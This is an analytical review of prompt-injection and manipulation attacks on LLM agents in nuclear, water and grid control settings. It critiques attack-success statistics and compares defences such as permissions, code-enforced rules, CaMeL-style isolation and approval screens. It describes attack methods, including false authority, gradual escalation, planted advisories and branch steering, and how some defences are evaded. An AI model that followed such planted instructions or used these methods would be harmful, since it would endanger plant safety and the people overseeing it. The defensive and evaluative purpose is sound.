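None of the four models Lee and colleagues tested is a leading developer's largest, though they call all four "frontier". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* both describe their models as small. The other two, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B, are mid-sized models with downloadable weights. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, the 26-billion-parameter version uses only 3.8 billion parameters at a time. Haiku 4.5 has a successor, described in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

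The choice of small models matters because GPT-5.4-mini's roles in the simulator included senior operator. For its coding tool, OpenAI suggests a larger model for planning, coordination and final judgement, and GPT-5.4-mini for narrower tasks. A larger model might do better as senior operator, but nobody has published a test of one in this simulator.

### Fresh attacks on two models

In the first experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adjusted them during the session. Over 574 sessions against each model, it succeeded in 23.7 per cent against GPT-5.4-mini (95 per cent confidence interval 20.4 to 27.3) and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 (33.7 to 41.4). The intervals do not overlap, so GPT-5.4-mini was probably the safer of the two under these attacks.

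| Strategy, fresh attacks | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
| Extracting hidden information | 9.0% | 10.6% |

False authority worked best against both models. The models differed most when the attacker impersonated the plant manager to get a high-level action carried out, which succeeded in 24.2 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 50.0 per cent against Haiku. Attempts to game the simulated human's approval succeeded in 37.5 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 49.2 per cent against Haiku. The approval step therefore often failed to stop these attacks, even though it followed fixed rules.

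The success rate in the table counts lost safety functions, not leaked text, so the last row does not support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the operators' instructions are well protected against theft. An attacker could have obtained the instructions in every session without changing the rate.

More seriously, the paper gives no failure rate for sessions without an attacker. Half the test conditions include a small coolant leak that starts after 30 time steps, and the crew is expected to authorise emergency water injection in response. A weak crew might lose the plant even without an attack. Lee and colleagues say they record such failures separately, but they don't report how many there were. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the 23.7 or 37.5 per cent the attacks caused.

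### The same guardrails with two different crews

The first experiment also tested whether the plant's defences helped. The guardrails had ten optional layers, including a check on each message's signature, a second approval for serious actions, a requirement to cite a procedure and a limit on how often anyone could send messages. Some sessions included the adviser, which could object but not veto. Each percentage in the table comes from about 72 sessions.

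| Plant | Adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, no guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails | Haiku 4.5, no guardrails | Haiku 4.5, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Absent | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Steady | Present | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the second row, with a steady plant, guardrails and an adviser, attacks succeeded in 1.4 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 43.1 per cent against Haiku. Lee and colleagues call the attacks identical, but also explain that the attacker wrote new messages for each model in this experiment. Both models had the same defences, and the attacker drew on the same set of strategies against each.

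In that row, adding the guardrails cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 13 to 1, which is hard to attribute to chance. For Haiku the number rose from 24 to 31, which could easily be due to chance. Across all conditions, attack success rates with guardrails were 6.9 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.1 points higher for Haiku. These results are fairly good evidence that the guardrails helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Haiku in at least one setting, but only weak evidence that they harmed Haiku.

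Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails act only on structured outputs such as action requests and procedure citations. They say Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the checks did not recognise. This could explain why the guardrails failed to help Haiku, but not why they would make it worse, since a check that never triggers should have no effect.

The paper also says that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. Its table contradicts this, because each model's rate rose in some cases and fell in others after guardrails were added. The text places GPT-5.4-mini's 11.1-point fall in the runs without an adviser, but the table shows it in the runs with one.

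The adviser's results are similarly mixed. In a steady plant with guardrails, adding an adviser lowered the attack success rate by 19.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points for Haiku. Lee and colleagues report from the logs that Haiku's adviser approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4-mini's adviser opposed, though they don't say how many. Haiku's crew did better with an adviser in the other three comparisons. In one of these, a coolant leak without guardrails, the adviser raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 23.6 to 40.3 per cent. Averaged over all four comparisons, the adviser lowered the rate by about three points for both models.

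Lee and colleagues caution that the most striking result comes from one combination of settings run with a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). They call the largest effects "motivating rather than definitive" until someone repeats them with other seeds. In any case, a plant considering these defences should test them with the model it plans to use.

### Recorded attacks on four models

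In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. Every model received the same messages in the same order, and the attacker could not react to the replies. The overall success rates were similar, ranging from 8.7 to 12.1 per cent.

| Strategy, recorded attacks | Sessions | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
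| False authority | 31 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 41 | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency | 48 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extracting hidden information | 29 | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| All recorded attacks | 149 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 11.4% |

False authority was again the most successful strategy against GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku, the most consistent finding across the two experiments. It was the least successful against Qwen, though that result is based on two successes in 31 sessions.

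Some of the paper's explanations do not hold once two more models are tested. Attempts to hide alarms about the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure, rarely succeeded in the first experiment, and Lee and colleagues credit a hard-coded lock that blocks forbidden alarm changes. But this lock was one of the optional guardrails, which were off in half the conditions, and the same kind of attack succeeded against Gemma in 7 of 18 recorded sessions. The lock may have helped, but the operators' behaviour evidently mattered too.

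### What the reversed ranking means

GPT-5.4-mini did better than Haiku against fresh attacks and slightly worse against recorded ones. The two sets of rates measure different things, so they are not evidence that either model became safer between the experiments.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They criticise a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the other had one. In the control-room study, the simulator judges success the same way throughout, but the two rates estimate different quantities. The fresh-attack rate estimates how often an attacker who watches this particular crew will succeed, while the replay rate estimates how often a script written for some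 other session will.

How the researchers chose the recordings also affects the rates. They started with 574 sessions, kept 217 after filtering, and replayed 149 of those. One filter removed every session with fewer than three attack messages. Since a session ends when an attack succeeds, and almost all successes came within the first three turns, this filter probably removed many of the quickest successes. The replayed set also has no sessions from the condition that produced the 1.4 and 43.1 per cent results. This cannot explain the fall in rates, because without that condition the fresh-attack rates would be about 27 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 37 per cent for Haiku.

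The recordings may also favour one model. The attacker originally wrote some of these messages while responding to a particular crew, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the set towards that crew's weaknesses. They don't name the crew's model, but one clue suggests it was GPT-5.4-mini. In the missing condition, every source session that survived the other filters was a clear failure for the attacker, which fits GPT-5.4-mini's 1.4 per cent far better than Haiku's 43.1 per cent. If so, the recordings were tailored to GPT-5.4-mini and would tend to make it look worse.

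The reversal is also small. GPT-5.4-mini lost 17 of the 149 sessions and Haiku lost 13, and chance could easily account for a difference of four. The replay therefore shows no clear difference in safety between the two models against these scripts.

The fresh attacks give a utility better evidence for choosing between the two models, because a real attacker can also react. But the resulting ranking applies only to the attacker and simulator tested.

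### Do the models fail on different attacks?

None of the 149 recorded sessions succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses are "nearly disjoint", meaning an attack that works on one model seldom works on another. If they are right, one model could catch another's mistakes.

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, however. Suppose each model fails at its observed rate and its failures have nothing to do with the others'. The probability that a session beats at least one model is

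1 − (1 − 0.114)(1 − 0.087)(1 − 0.121)(1 − 0.114) ≈ 0.37

That is about 55 of the 149 sessions. The probability that a session succeeds against all four is 0.114 × 0.087 × 0.121 × 0.114, or about 0.00014, so the expected number is 0.02. The paper's counts of unique and shared failures allow a fuller comparison.

| Models beaten by the session | Sessions observed | Sessions expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
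| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

Thirteen sessions beat two or more models, compared with about 9 expected by chance. If the models' weaknesses were disjoint, the number would have been lower than chance predicts. The excess is too small to prove that the models share weaknesses. The data do rule out the possibility that every session that beat the strongest model also beat all the others, because 13 sessions would then have beaten all four.

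The same pattern could even come from a single model with the same weaknesses in every run. If one model went through the 149 sessions four times, with an 11 per cent chance of failing each session each time, it would fail about 55 sessions at least once and almost certainly none all four times.

Luck of this kind is a real possibility. The organisers of the large public competition that CAISI described later reran 2,679 successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them failed on the second try against the same model. Lee and colleagues ran each recorded session only once per model, so they cannot distinguish a lasting weakness from an unlucky run.

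Gemma's failure in 7 of 18 sessions about pressuriser alarms is the clearest sign of a possible distinct weakness. If Gemma were equally vulnerable to every kind of attack, the chance of seven or more failures in those sessions would be about 0.4 per cent. But the paper reports 36 such results, covering nine attack goals for each of four models, and the chance of at least one this extreme by luck is about one in eight. The result deserves a follow-up but does not establish a pattern.

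Repeated runs could show whether the models differ or the original results were luck. If a session's attack succeeded against Gemma in nine runs out of ten and against Haiku in none, the two models would clearly differ on that attack. If it succeeded against each about once in ten runs, the original result was probably luck. Running every session ten times against all four models would take 5,960 sessions. Lee and colleagues announce the release of their simulator, recordings and replay tools, which would let others run this test, though the Hugging Face page for *NRT-Bench* listed no linked dataset.

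### A panel of models with vetoes

Lee and colleagues propose a panel in which an action goes ahead only if every model independently allows it. Since no recorded session succeeded against all four models, they calculate that such a panel would have reduced the attack success rate to 0 per cent. They describe this as an upper limit on a panel's performance, and note that a working panel would have to deal with delay, cost, disagreement and attackers who adapt.

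If the models' failures were merely independent, a four-model panel would also be expected to complete all 149 sessions without a failure, so the calculation does not depend on the models having different weaknesses. Independence is a strong assumption, however, and a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent is still plausible after 149 sessions without a failure.

Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that it is too optimistic to assume models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict.

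Checking the models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on the same mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer in mathematics is not the same as a successful attack. Still, an operator that wants to rely on a panel needs to measure these joint failures directly.

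An adaptive attacker could make shared failures more common by first developing attacks against the panel's strongest member. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, also beat each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The control-room recordings contain no attacks written to beat a whole panel, so they provide little evidence of how a panel would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

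No panel has run the simulated plant. In the replay, each model controlled its own copy, and the copies could end up in different states after the first message. A panel would share one plant and vote on each proposed action. It could also cause harm by blocking a necessary action. During the coolant leak, for example, the crew must authorise emergency water injection, and an attacker could block it by misleading just one panel member. A fair test of a panel would let the attacker adapt to all its members at once and count harmful vetoes as failures.

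## How findings change the architecture

After a red team reports how a system failed, someone has to decide which part of the system to change. In an invented example, a water company's maintenance assistant reads suppliers' advisories and can open work orders. The red team plants a mostly accurate advisory about worn seals on a booster pump. One sentence in it instructs facilities to raise the pump's pressure setpoint (the controller's target value) and claims that engineering has approved the change. In 9 of 30 runs, the assistant opens a work order requesting the new setpoint. The work-order software forwards the request to the control room, where an operator can accept it with one click.

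### From the failure to its cause

The company first needs to reproduce the failure in a way it can repeat later. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a database that stores each attack with the model version, tool permissions and outcome, so that engineers can still interpret the result after an update. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a program that looks for injections in packaged instructions for agents. For each weakness, the program records a severity, an explanation and a quotation of the text at fault, then writes a separate repair. A reviewer can check the quotation against the original, whereas a general verdict such as "unsafe" is harder to check.

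Testers should also confirm that the attack could have worked. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a replication study's advice to report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the necessary action was available.

Next, the team changes one component at a time. Without the planted sentence, the assistant requests no setpoint changes in 30 runs, so the sentence is the trigger. A tester then sends the same work order directly to the work-order software, bypassing the model, and the software accepts it. The assistant's account has permission to request setpoint changes, which the assistant never needed to do.

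The company could therefore intervene in at least four places: the portal that accepted the advisory, the model that followed it, the software that accepted the request, or the approval screen that did not show where the request came from. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), which concerns ordinary software bugs, points out that a repair need not be made at the root cause, because a guard further along can prevent the failure. This matters here because a water company cannot fix the root cause, which is that the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.

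### Why rewording the prompt is weak

The easiest repair is to add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it never to request setpoint changes. The original attack would probably fail on the next run, and the company might close the finding. But the assistant reads that line in the same stream of text as the attacker's sentence, and the attacker can reword the request as a return to the pump's design pressure. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that attackers can completely evade defences that recognise an instruction's wording. The new line may also make the assistant ignore genuine warnings about pressure.

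General-purpose prompt defences help somewhat. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converted three tests of agents' ordinary work into injection tests, with an attacker that could revise each attack up to 12 times. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday consumer apps, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time. Repeating the user's instructions with outside text cut this to 20.8 per cent, and marking the outside text as data cut it to 25.0 per cent. These are worthwhile reductions from a few lines of text, but at a success rate of one in five, an attacker would need to send only a few advisories to succeed.

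### Fewer permissions

If the company removes the assistant's permission to use the setpoint field, no wording of the advisory can make it request a setpoint change. This stops every attack that needs that permission, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but not attacks that misuse the assistant's remaining permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured which attacks permissions fail to stop by inserting malicious tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model. Of the attacks that got through, 14 (78 per cent) used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task. At the waterworks, a planted advisory could still make the assistant open an ordinary work order that takes the wrong pump out of service.

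Removing an unused permission doesn't affect ordinary tasks, but tighter limits can interfere with them. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), two strict permission systems lowered a GPT model's success on 24 ordinary tasks by 13 and 8 percentage points when no attack was present. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges from zero to more than 20 points.

### Rules enforced in code

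A permission controls whether the assistant can open a work order at all, while a rule in code can check what the work order contains. For example, the work-order software could reject any request to take a pump out of service while its standby is under repair. The model cannot override this rule, because the software applies it after the model has finished.

One such system, Progent, checks every tool call against written rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results on AgentDojo in which Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

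Progent performs much worse on a different test. The 2026 threat survey by Wang and colleagues classified 37 attack papers, reviewed 41 defences and ran eight of those defences on a new benchmark, AgentPI. In most earlier tests, the user's request already specifies what the agent should do. In AgentPI, the agent must read something before it can choose a tool, fill in a value, take one branch of an if-then instruction, make a calculation or follow instructions in a document the user named. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30 per cent of these tasks when it was not under attack.

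Progent's rules nearly eliminated attacks that switched the tool or abused the user's delegation. But the survey found that rules and similar checks failed against planted text that altered a value, invented a condition or distorted a calculation, because the rules allowed the resulting tool call. A rule at the waterworks could reject a pressure above the pump's limit, but it would allow a wrong pressure within it.

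The survey also measured delay. Task Shield, which uses a language model to compare each action with the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. Progent took 79 per cent as long, apparently because it refused so many tasks early, so a buyer who saw only the speed might mistake those refusals for efficiency.

AgentPI used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model, while Progent's AgentDojo result came from GPT-4o, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. How well rules work also depends on how the model expresses its actions. In the control-room experiment by Lee and colleagues, the same guardrails seemed to help one model much more than another.

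### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Isolation goes further by preventing outside text from reaching the part of the system that chooses actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls to make.
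2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where the program needs a value from outside text, a second model extracts it. This model cannot call tools or send instructions back to the planner.
3. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

The labels are necessary because a fixed plan still lets planted text change the contents of a permitted call, such as the pump named in a work order. With labels, the policy could forbid supplier-provided values in any field that affects the controls.

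CaMeL is one of the six designs in the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The strictest of the six lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Another gives each document to a separate model, so that a poisoned document can corrupt only its own result. The paper works through ten applications but doesn't measure the designs' trade-offs. In one of its cases, a file assistant commits in advance to two harmless commands, one to search for files and one to move them, but planted text still makes it move confidential files to a public drive.

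Other researchers have measured CaMeL's drawbacks and obtained very different results. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites the original result on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun on the same benchmark, and *MetaPI* adds results on two harder benchmarks.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
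| AgentDojo, original result | – | 77% | 84% |
| AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* rerun | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | – |
| AppWorld, *MetaPI* | 0% | 33.7% | 82.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, *MetaPI* | 0% | 0% | 82.2% |

No attack succeeded in any of the later tests, though *MetaPI* cautions that problems with delivering the planted text affected CaMeL's results. The loss of useful work ranges from slight to total. In Terminal-Bench's command-line jobs, the next command often depends on the output of the last, so a planner that cannot see any output has little information for choosing it. If an agent completes no tasks, its resistance to attack does not show that the defence is usable.

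*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for every window that might appear, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance but remained vulnerable to *branch steering*, in which a fake button or notice sends the agent down a branch of its own plan that suits the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's programs use a form of Python, which makes it hard to check them in advance and prove where information will flow.

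A simpler form of isolation can also be effective. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent on a pair of agents, one that reads and one that acts. Separating the agents cut the success rate to 0.31 per cent, or two attacks. Making a single agent work through structured messages cut it only to 14.18 per cent, and the two measures together stopped every attack. The attacks were a fixed set written for an undefended agent, so an attacker who knew about the separation might do better.

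### When the agent must act on what it reads

Isolation works least well for jobs like the waterworks assistant's. An engineer who tells it to "open whatever work orders this advisory requires" has deliberately let the advisory influence the assistant's actions. *From Models to Services* (2026) says that isolated designs cannot express tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data. The threat survey covers defences more generally and judges that 34 of the 41 cannot handle such tasks.

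That count comes from analysing the designs, and AgentPI did not test CaMeL or the other isolation systems. The nearest experiment is in *ARGUS*, where Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 tasks that depend on outside text and attacked each in eight ways. Two of the defences they tested, ACE and DRIFT, derive a plan from the user's request and hold later actions to it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
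|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Markers around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% |
| ToolFilter: allows only tools the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |

Planning first left the agent usable but not safe. ACE and DRIFT each lost five of the 37 tasks that the undefended agent completed, and about one attack in ten still worked. The loss was greater on harder tasks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that an agent with DRIFT completed 67.2 per cent of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but only 18.3 per cent on AgentDyn, compared with 30.0 per cent on AgentDyn without a defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) found a similarly sharp drop for every defence it tested on GPT-4o.

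ARGUS, Weng and colleagues' own system, lets outside text influence an action but traces each value back to the passage that supplied it. It allows the action only if trustworthy passages justify it and it stays within the user's request. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, the overall success rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent, but the rate for attacks passed from one agent to another rose from 2.5 to 15.0 per cent. They had only one scored attempt per attack, so the test was fairly lenient. ARGUS also uses a language model to decide which passages to trust, so it cannot offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

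The two-model design by Jacob and colleagues could be a compromise for the waterworks, because most advisories follow a pattern. The first model would pass on only an equipment number, a fault category and a level of urgency. An advisory that didn't fit those fields would go to an engineer.

### Verified sources

The company could instead require suppliers to sign their advisories digitally. A signature stops outsiders from posing as a supplier and reveals any change made in transit. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls authentication and records of origin the main protection against impersonation and poisoned context. But a signature does not help if an attacker has taken over the supplier's systems, or if the supplier signs a document in which someone else has planted text.

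*MetaPI* treats planted text as an injection only if the result exceeds the sender's authority, which is a useful test of what a verified sender should be able to do. A job applicant, for instance, may describe their own skills but may not declare that the personnel department has approved them. Similarly, a pump supplier may state that its seals wear out early but may not approve a setpoint change at the plant. If the statement about the seals is false, the problem is bad data, and the plant needs an inspection or an independent measurement to discover it.

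Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combined cryptographic records of origin with rules and other checks, and report detecting every attack in their evaluation with no false alarms. Rajagopalan's company sells security products, and the attacks were examples chosen to represent six categories, so the perfect score deserves some caution. *AGATE* (2026), which tracks where the material in each action came from, had difficulty when an agent rewrote a value or reused text for a legitimate purpose, both of which agents do routinely. Signatures also require effort from suppliers, and a plant that rejects unsigned advisories might delay acting on an urgent recall from a small manufacturer.

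### Approval that shows where a request came from

A person can catch a bad request that every automatic check has passed, but only if the screen shows what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four screens, to approve or deny an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from raw invoices that the user had said not to share.

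| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

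Giving reviewers more information clearly helped. Whether rearranging it helped is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and results at a plant might be worse. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, whereas an operator might see one harmful request in several thousand and stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. On the other hand, operators know their equipment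 far better than the volunteers knew a fictional company's invoices.

Asking for approval less often should help people pay attention when it matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84 per cent drop in approval prompts when its coding tool was allowed to act freely inside a restricted environment. The text of each approval request should also come from the software that will carry out the action. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), where language models acted as the approvers, an agent's justification made them more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. A summary generated from the action's real effect largely removed this influence.

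For the pump, a good screen would show the old and new pressures, the supplier's sentence that prompted the change, and a note that no engineering approval is on record.

### Taking the model out of the decision

The company could let the assistant summarise advisories and have an engineer open the work orders. Alternatively, a conventional program could match the equipment number to the asset register and open a standard inspection. In either case, planted text can no longer trigger an action. It can still mislead the engineer through a false summary, and the conventional program handles only the advisories its designers expected.

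The case for this option is mostly logical, since a model with no part in a decision cannot change it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the trade-off for a database assistant. If ordinary code processes the results and the model never reads them, text hidden in the database cannot reach the model, but the model also cannot notice when the results don't answer the question. For actions on physical equipment, a model can still write the proposal while a fixed check based on the plant's physics makes the final decision.

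### Could a more robust model be the repair?

Some developers expect training to make models resistant enough that most of these restrictions become unnecessary. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* provides evidence for this view. Planted text reached the GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never tried to follow its instructions. The permission systems in that experiment had no attempts to block, and they made the model slightly less useful. A resistant model could also handle the flexible reading tasks that isolation rules out.

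Changes to a model's internal design may also help. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a model that labels every fragment of text with its origin and uses the label to limit what the fragment can influence. The paper reports that the model withstood attackers with full access to its internals. This design partly answers Pant and colleagues' objection that models process all text the same way, whoever wrote it.

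The opposing view is that safety must not depend on the model at all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences both rely on current kinds of language model. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, some attacks worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and several model families. In *MetaPI*, attackers that could revise their text succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time even against the more robust models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Trained attackers have also succeeded against models that looked secure against fixed attacks.

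For actions that could damage equipment or hurt someone, the second view is more convincing. A water company can show that its work-order software rejects every setpoint request from the assistant, but it cannot run enough tests to show that the model's failure rate is acceptably low, and the vendor may replace the model next month. For document search, where a person checks the answer and the assistant controls no equipment, a robust model with limited permissions may be enough. Better models are still useful in the plant because they will send fewer bad requests to the other defences.

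### The repair and its retest

In the invented example, the company removes the setpoint field from the assistant's account and adds the supplier's original wording to every work order. It rejects full isolation because too many advisories need interpretation, and it does not require signatures because several suppliers cannot provide them. It keeps the extra line in the prompt but does not consider it the fix.

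A tester first sends setpoint requests directly to the work-order software, which now rejects all of them. The red team then repeats the original attack 30 times. The assistant requests no setpoint changes, but in eight runs it copies the pressure advice into the work order's description, where a technician might follow it. The supplier's wording appears beside the description, so the technician can at least see that no engineer wrote the advice.

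The team also runs 200 genuine advisories from previous years. Before the repair, the assistant opened the right work order for 184 of them, and now it does so for 181. The three it lost called for real setpoint changes, which an engineer will handle from now on. The company accepts this change, but without the test it would not have known to assign that work to an engineer. *ContraFix* (2026), on repairing software vulnerabilities, also advises accepting a repair only if it removes the weakness without rejecting valid behaviour. It recommends searching related code for the same flaw as well. At the waterworks, that search finds a second field through which the assistant could have changed an alarm limit.

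Finally, the red team tries new attacks on the repaired system. One advisory leads the assistant to open an ordinary work order that takes the standby pump out of service while the main pump is under repair. Removing permissions cannot stop this attack, because opening such work orders is the assistant's job. The company adds to the code the rule that protects standby pumps, then tests again.

Both attacks become regression tests, which the company repeats after any change to the model, its instructions, the tools or the work-order form. Each test has two parts. The first sends the forbidden request directly to the software, without the model, and a single acceptance blocks the release. The second runs the planted advisory and several reworded versions through the whole system many times, because the assistant's behaviour varies. A rise from eight bad descriptions in 30 to 20 in 30 would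 be worth investigating even if every setpoint request still failed.

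## A grid safety check attacked, repaired and tested again

Whether an action on a power grid is safe depends on how electricity will flow afterwards, which a list of permitted commands cannot determine. Researchers therefore put a *safety gate* between the agent and the equipment to decide whether a proposed physical action goes ahead. The gate usually tries the action on a *digital twin*, a computer model of the network, and blocks it if a voltage or current in the model exceeds its limit. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas, describes an attack on such a gate, a redesign, an attack on the redesign and a further repair.

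### A perfect score against its own model

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for LLM agents that open power lines, adjust generators or disconnect customers. In the test, a program rather than an LLM stood in for an agent under attack and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. The gate released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210.

The perfect score was almost inevitable, because Rafy used the same network model, measurements and limits to label actions as unsafe and to check them. As Rafy acknowledges, it shows only that the software follows its own rule. A second experiment is more informative because it gave the gate wrong data. The table shows the share of unsafe actions the gate then approved.

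| Error in the gate's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loads too high or too low, by up to | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Lines able to carry less than the model assumes, by | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

The load errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while the overstated line ratings all pushed the gate towards approval. Rafy did not test voltage limits, outdated records of which lines are connected, or errors chosen to mislead the gate, as an attacker's would be.

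### Two checkers with one source

An agent and its gate usually read the same measurements. If those measurements are false, the agent can propose an unsafe action and the gate can approve it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the action is safe.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many separate faults it takes to affect enough reviewers to carry a vote. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers read the same outdated sensor feed, one fault is enough. They prove that adding reviewers while still requiring only three approvals can never raise the number of faults needed.

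*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the benefit of a second source with that of a second model. Two checks had to approve each proposed change to a software system, and some of the data they read was out of date. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe change.

| | Both checks read the same source | One check reads an independent source |
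|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Adding a second source helped far more than adding a second model. A panel of different models, like the one proposed for the nuclear control room, would therefore gain little if every model read the same faulty instruments. However, two models with separate sources still approved 41.4 per cent of unsafe changes when every source was out of date. The benefit of a second source also disappeared in a test on financial tables, where the small models doing the checking judged answers poorly whatever they read.

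A control centre's check for bad data is no sure protection either. The centre cannot measure everything, so it uses *state estimation* to find the condition of the grid that best fits the available readings. It then raises an alarm if the fit is poor:

‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > *τ*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x̂* is the estimated condition of the grid, *Hx̂* is what the meters should read in that condition, and *τ* is the alarm threshold. False readings that agree with one another keep the left side small, as with the two altered flow meters on a pipe.

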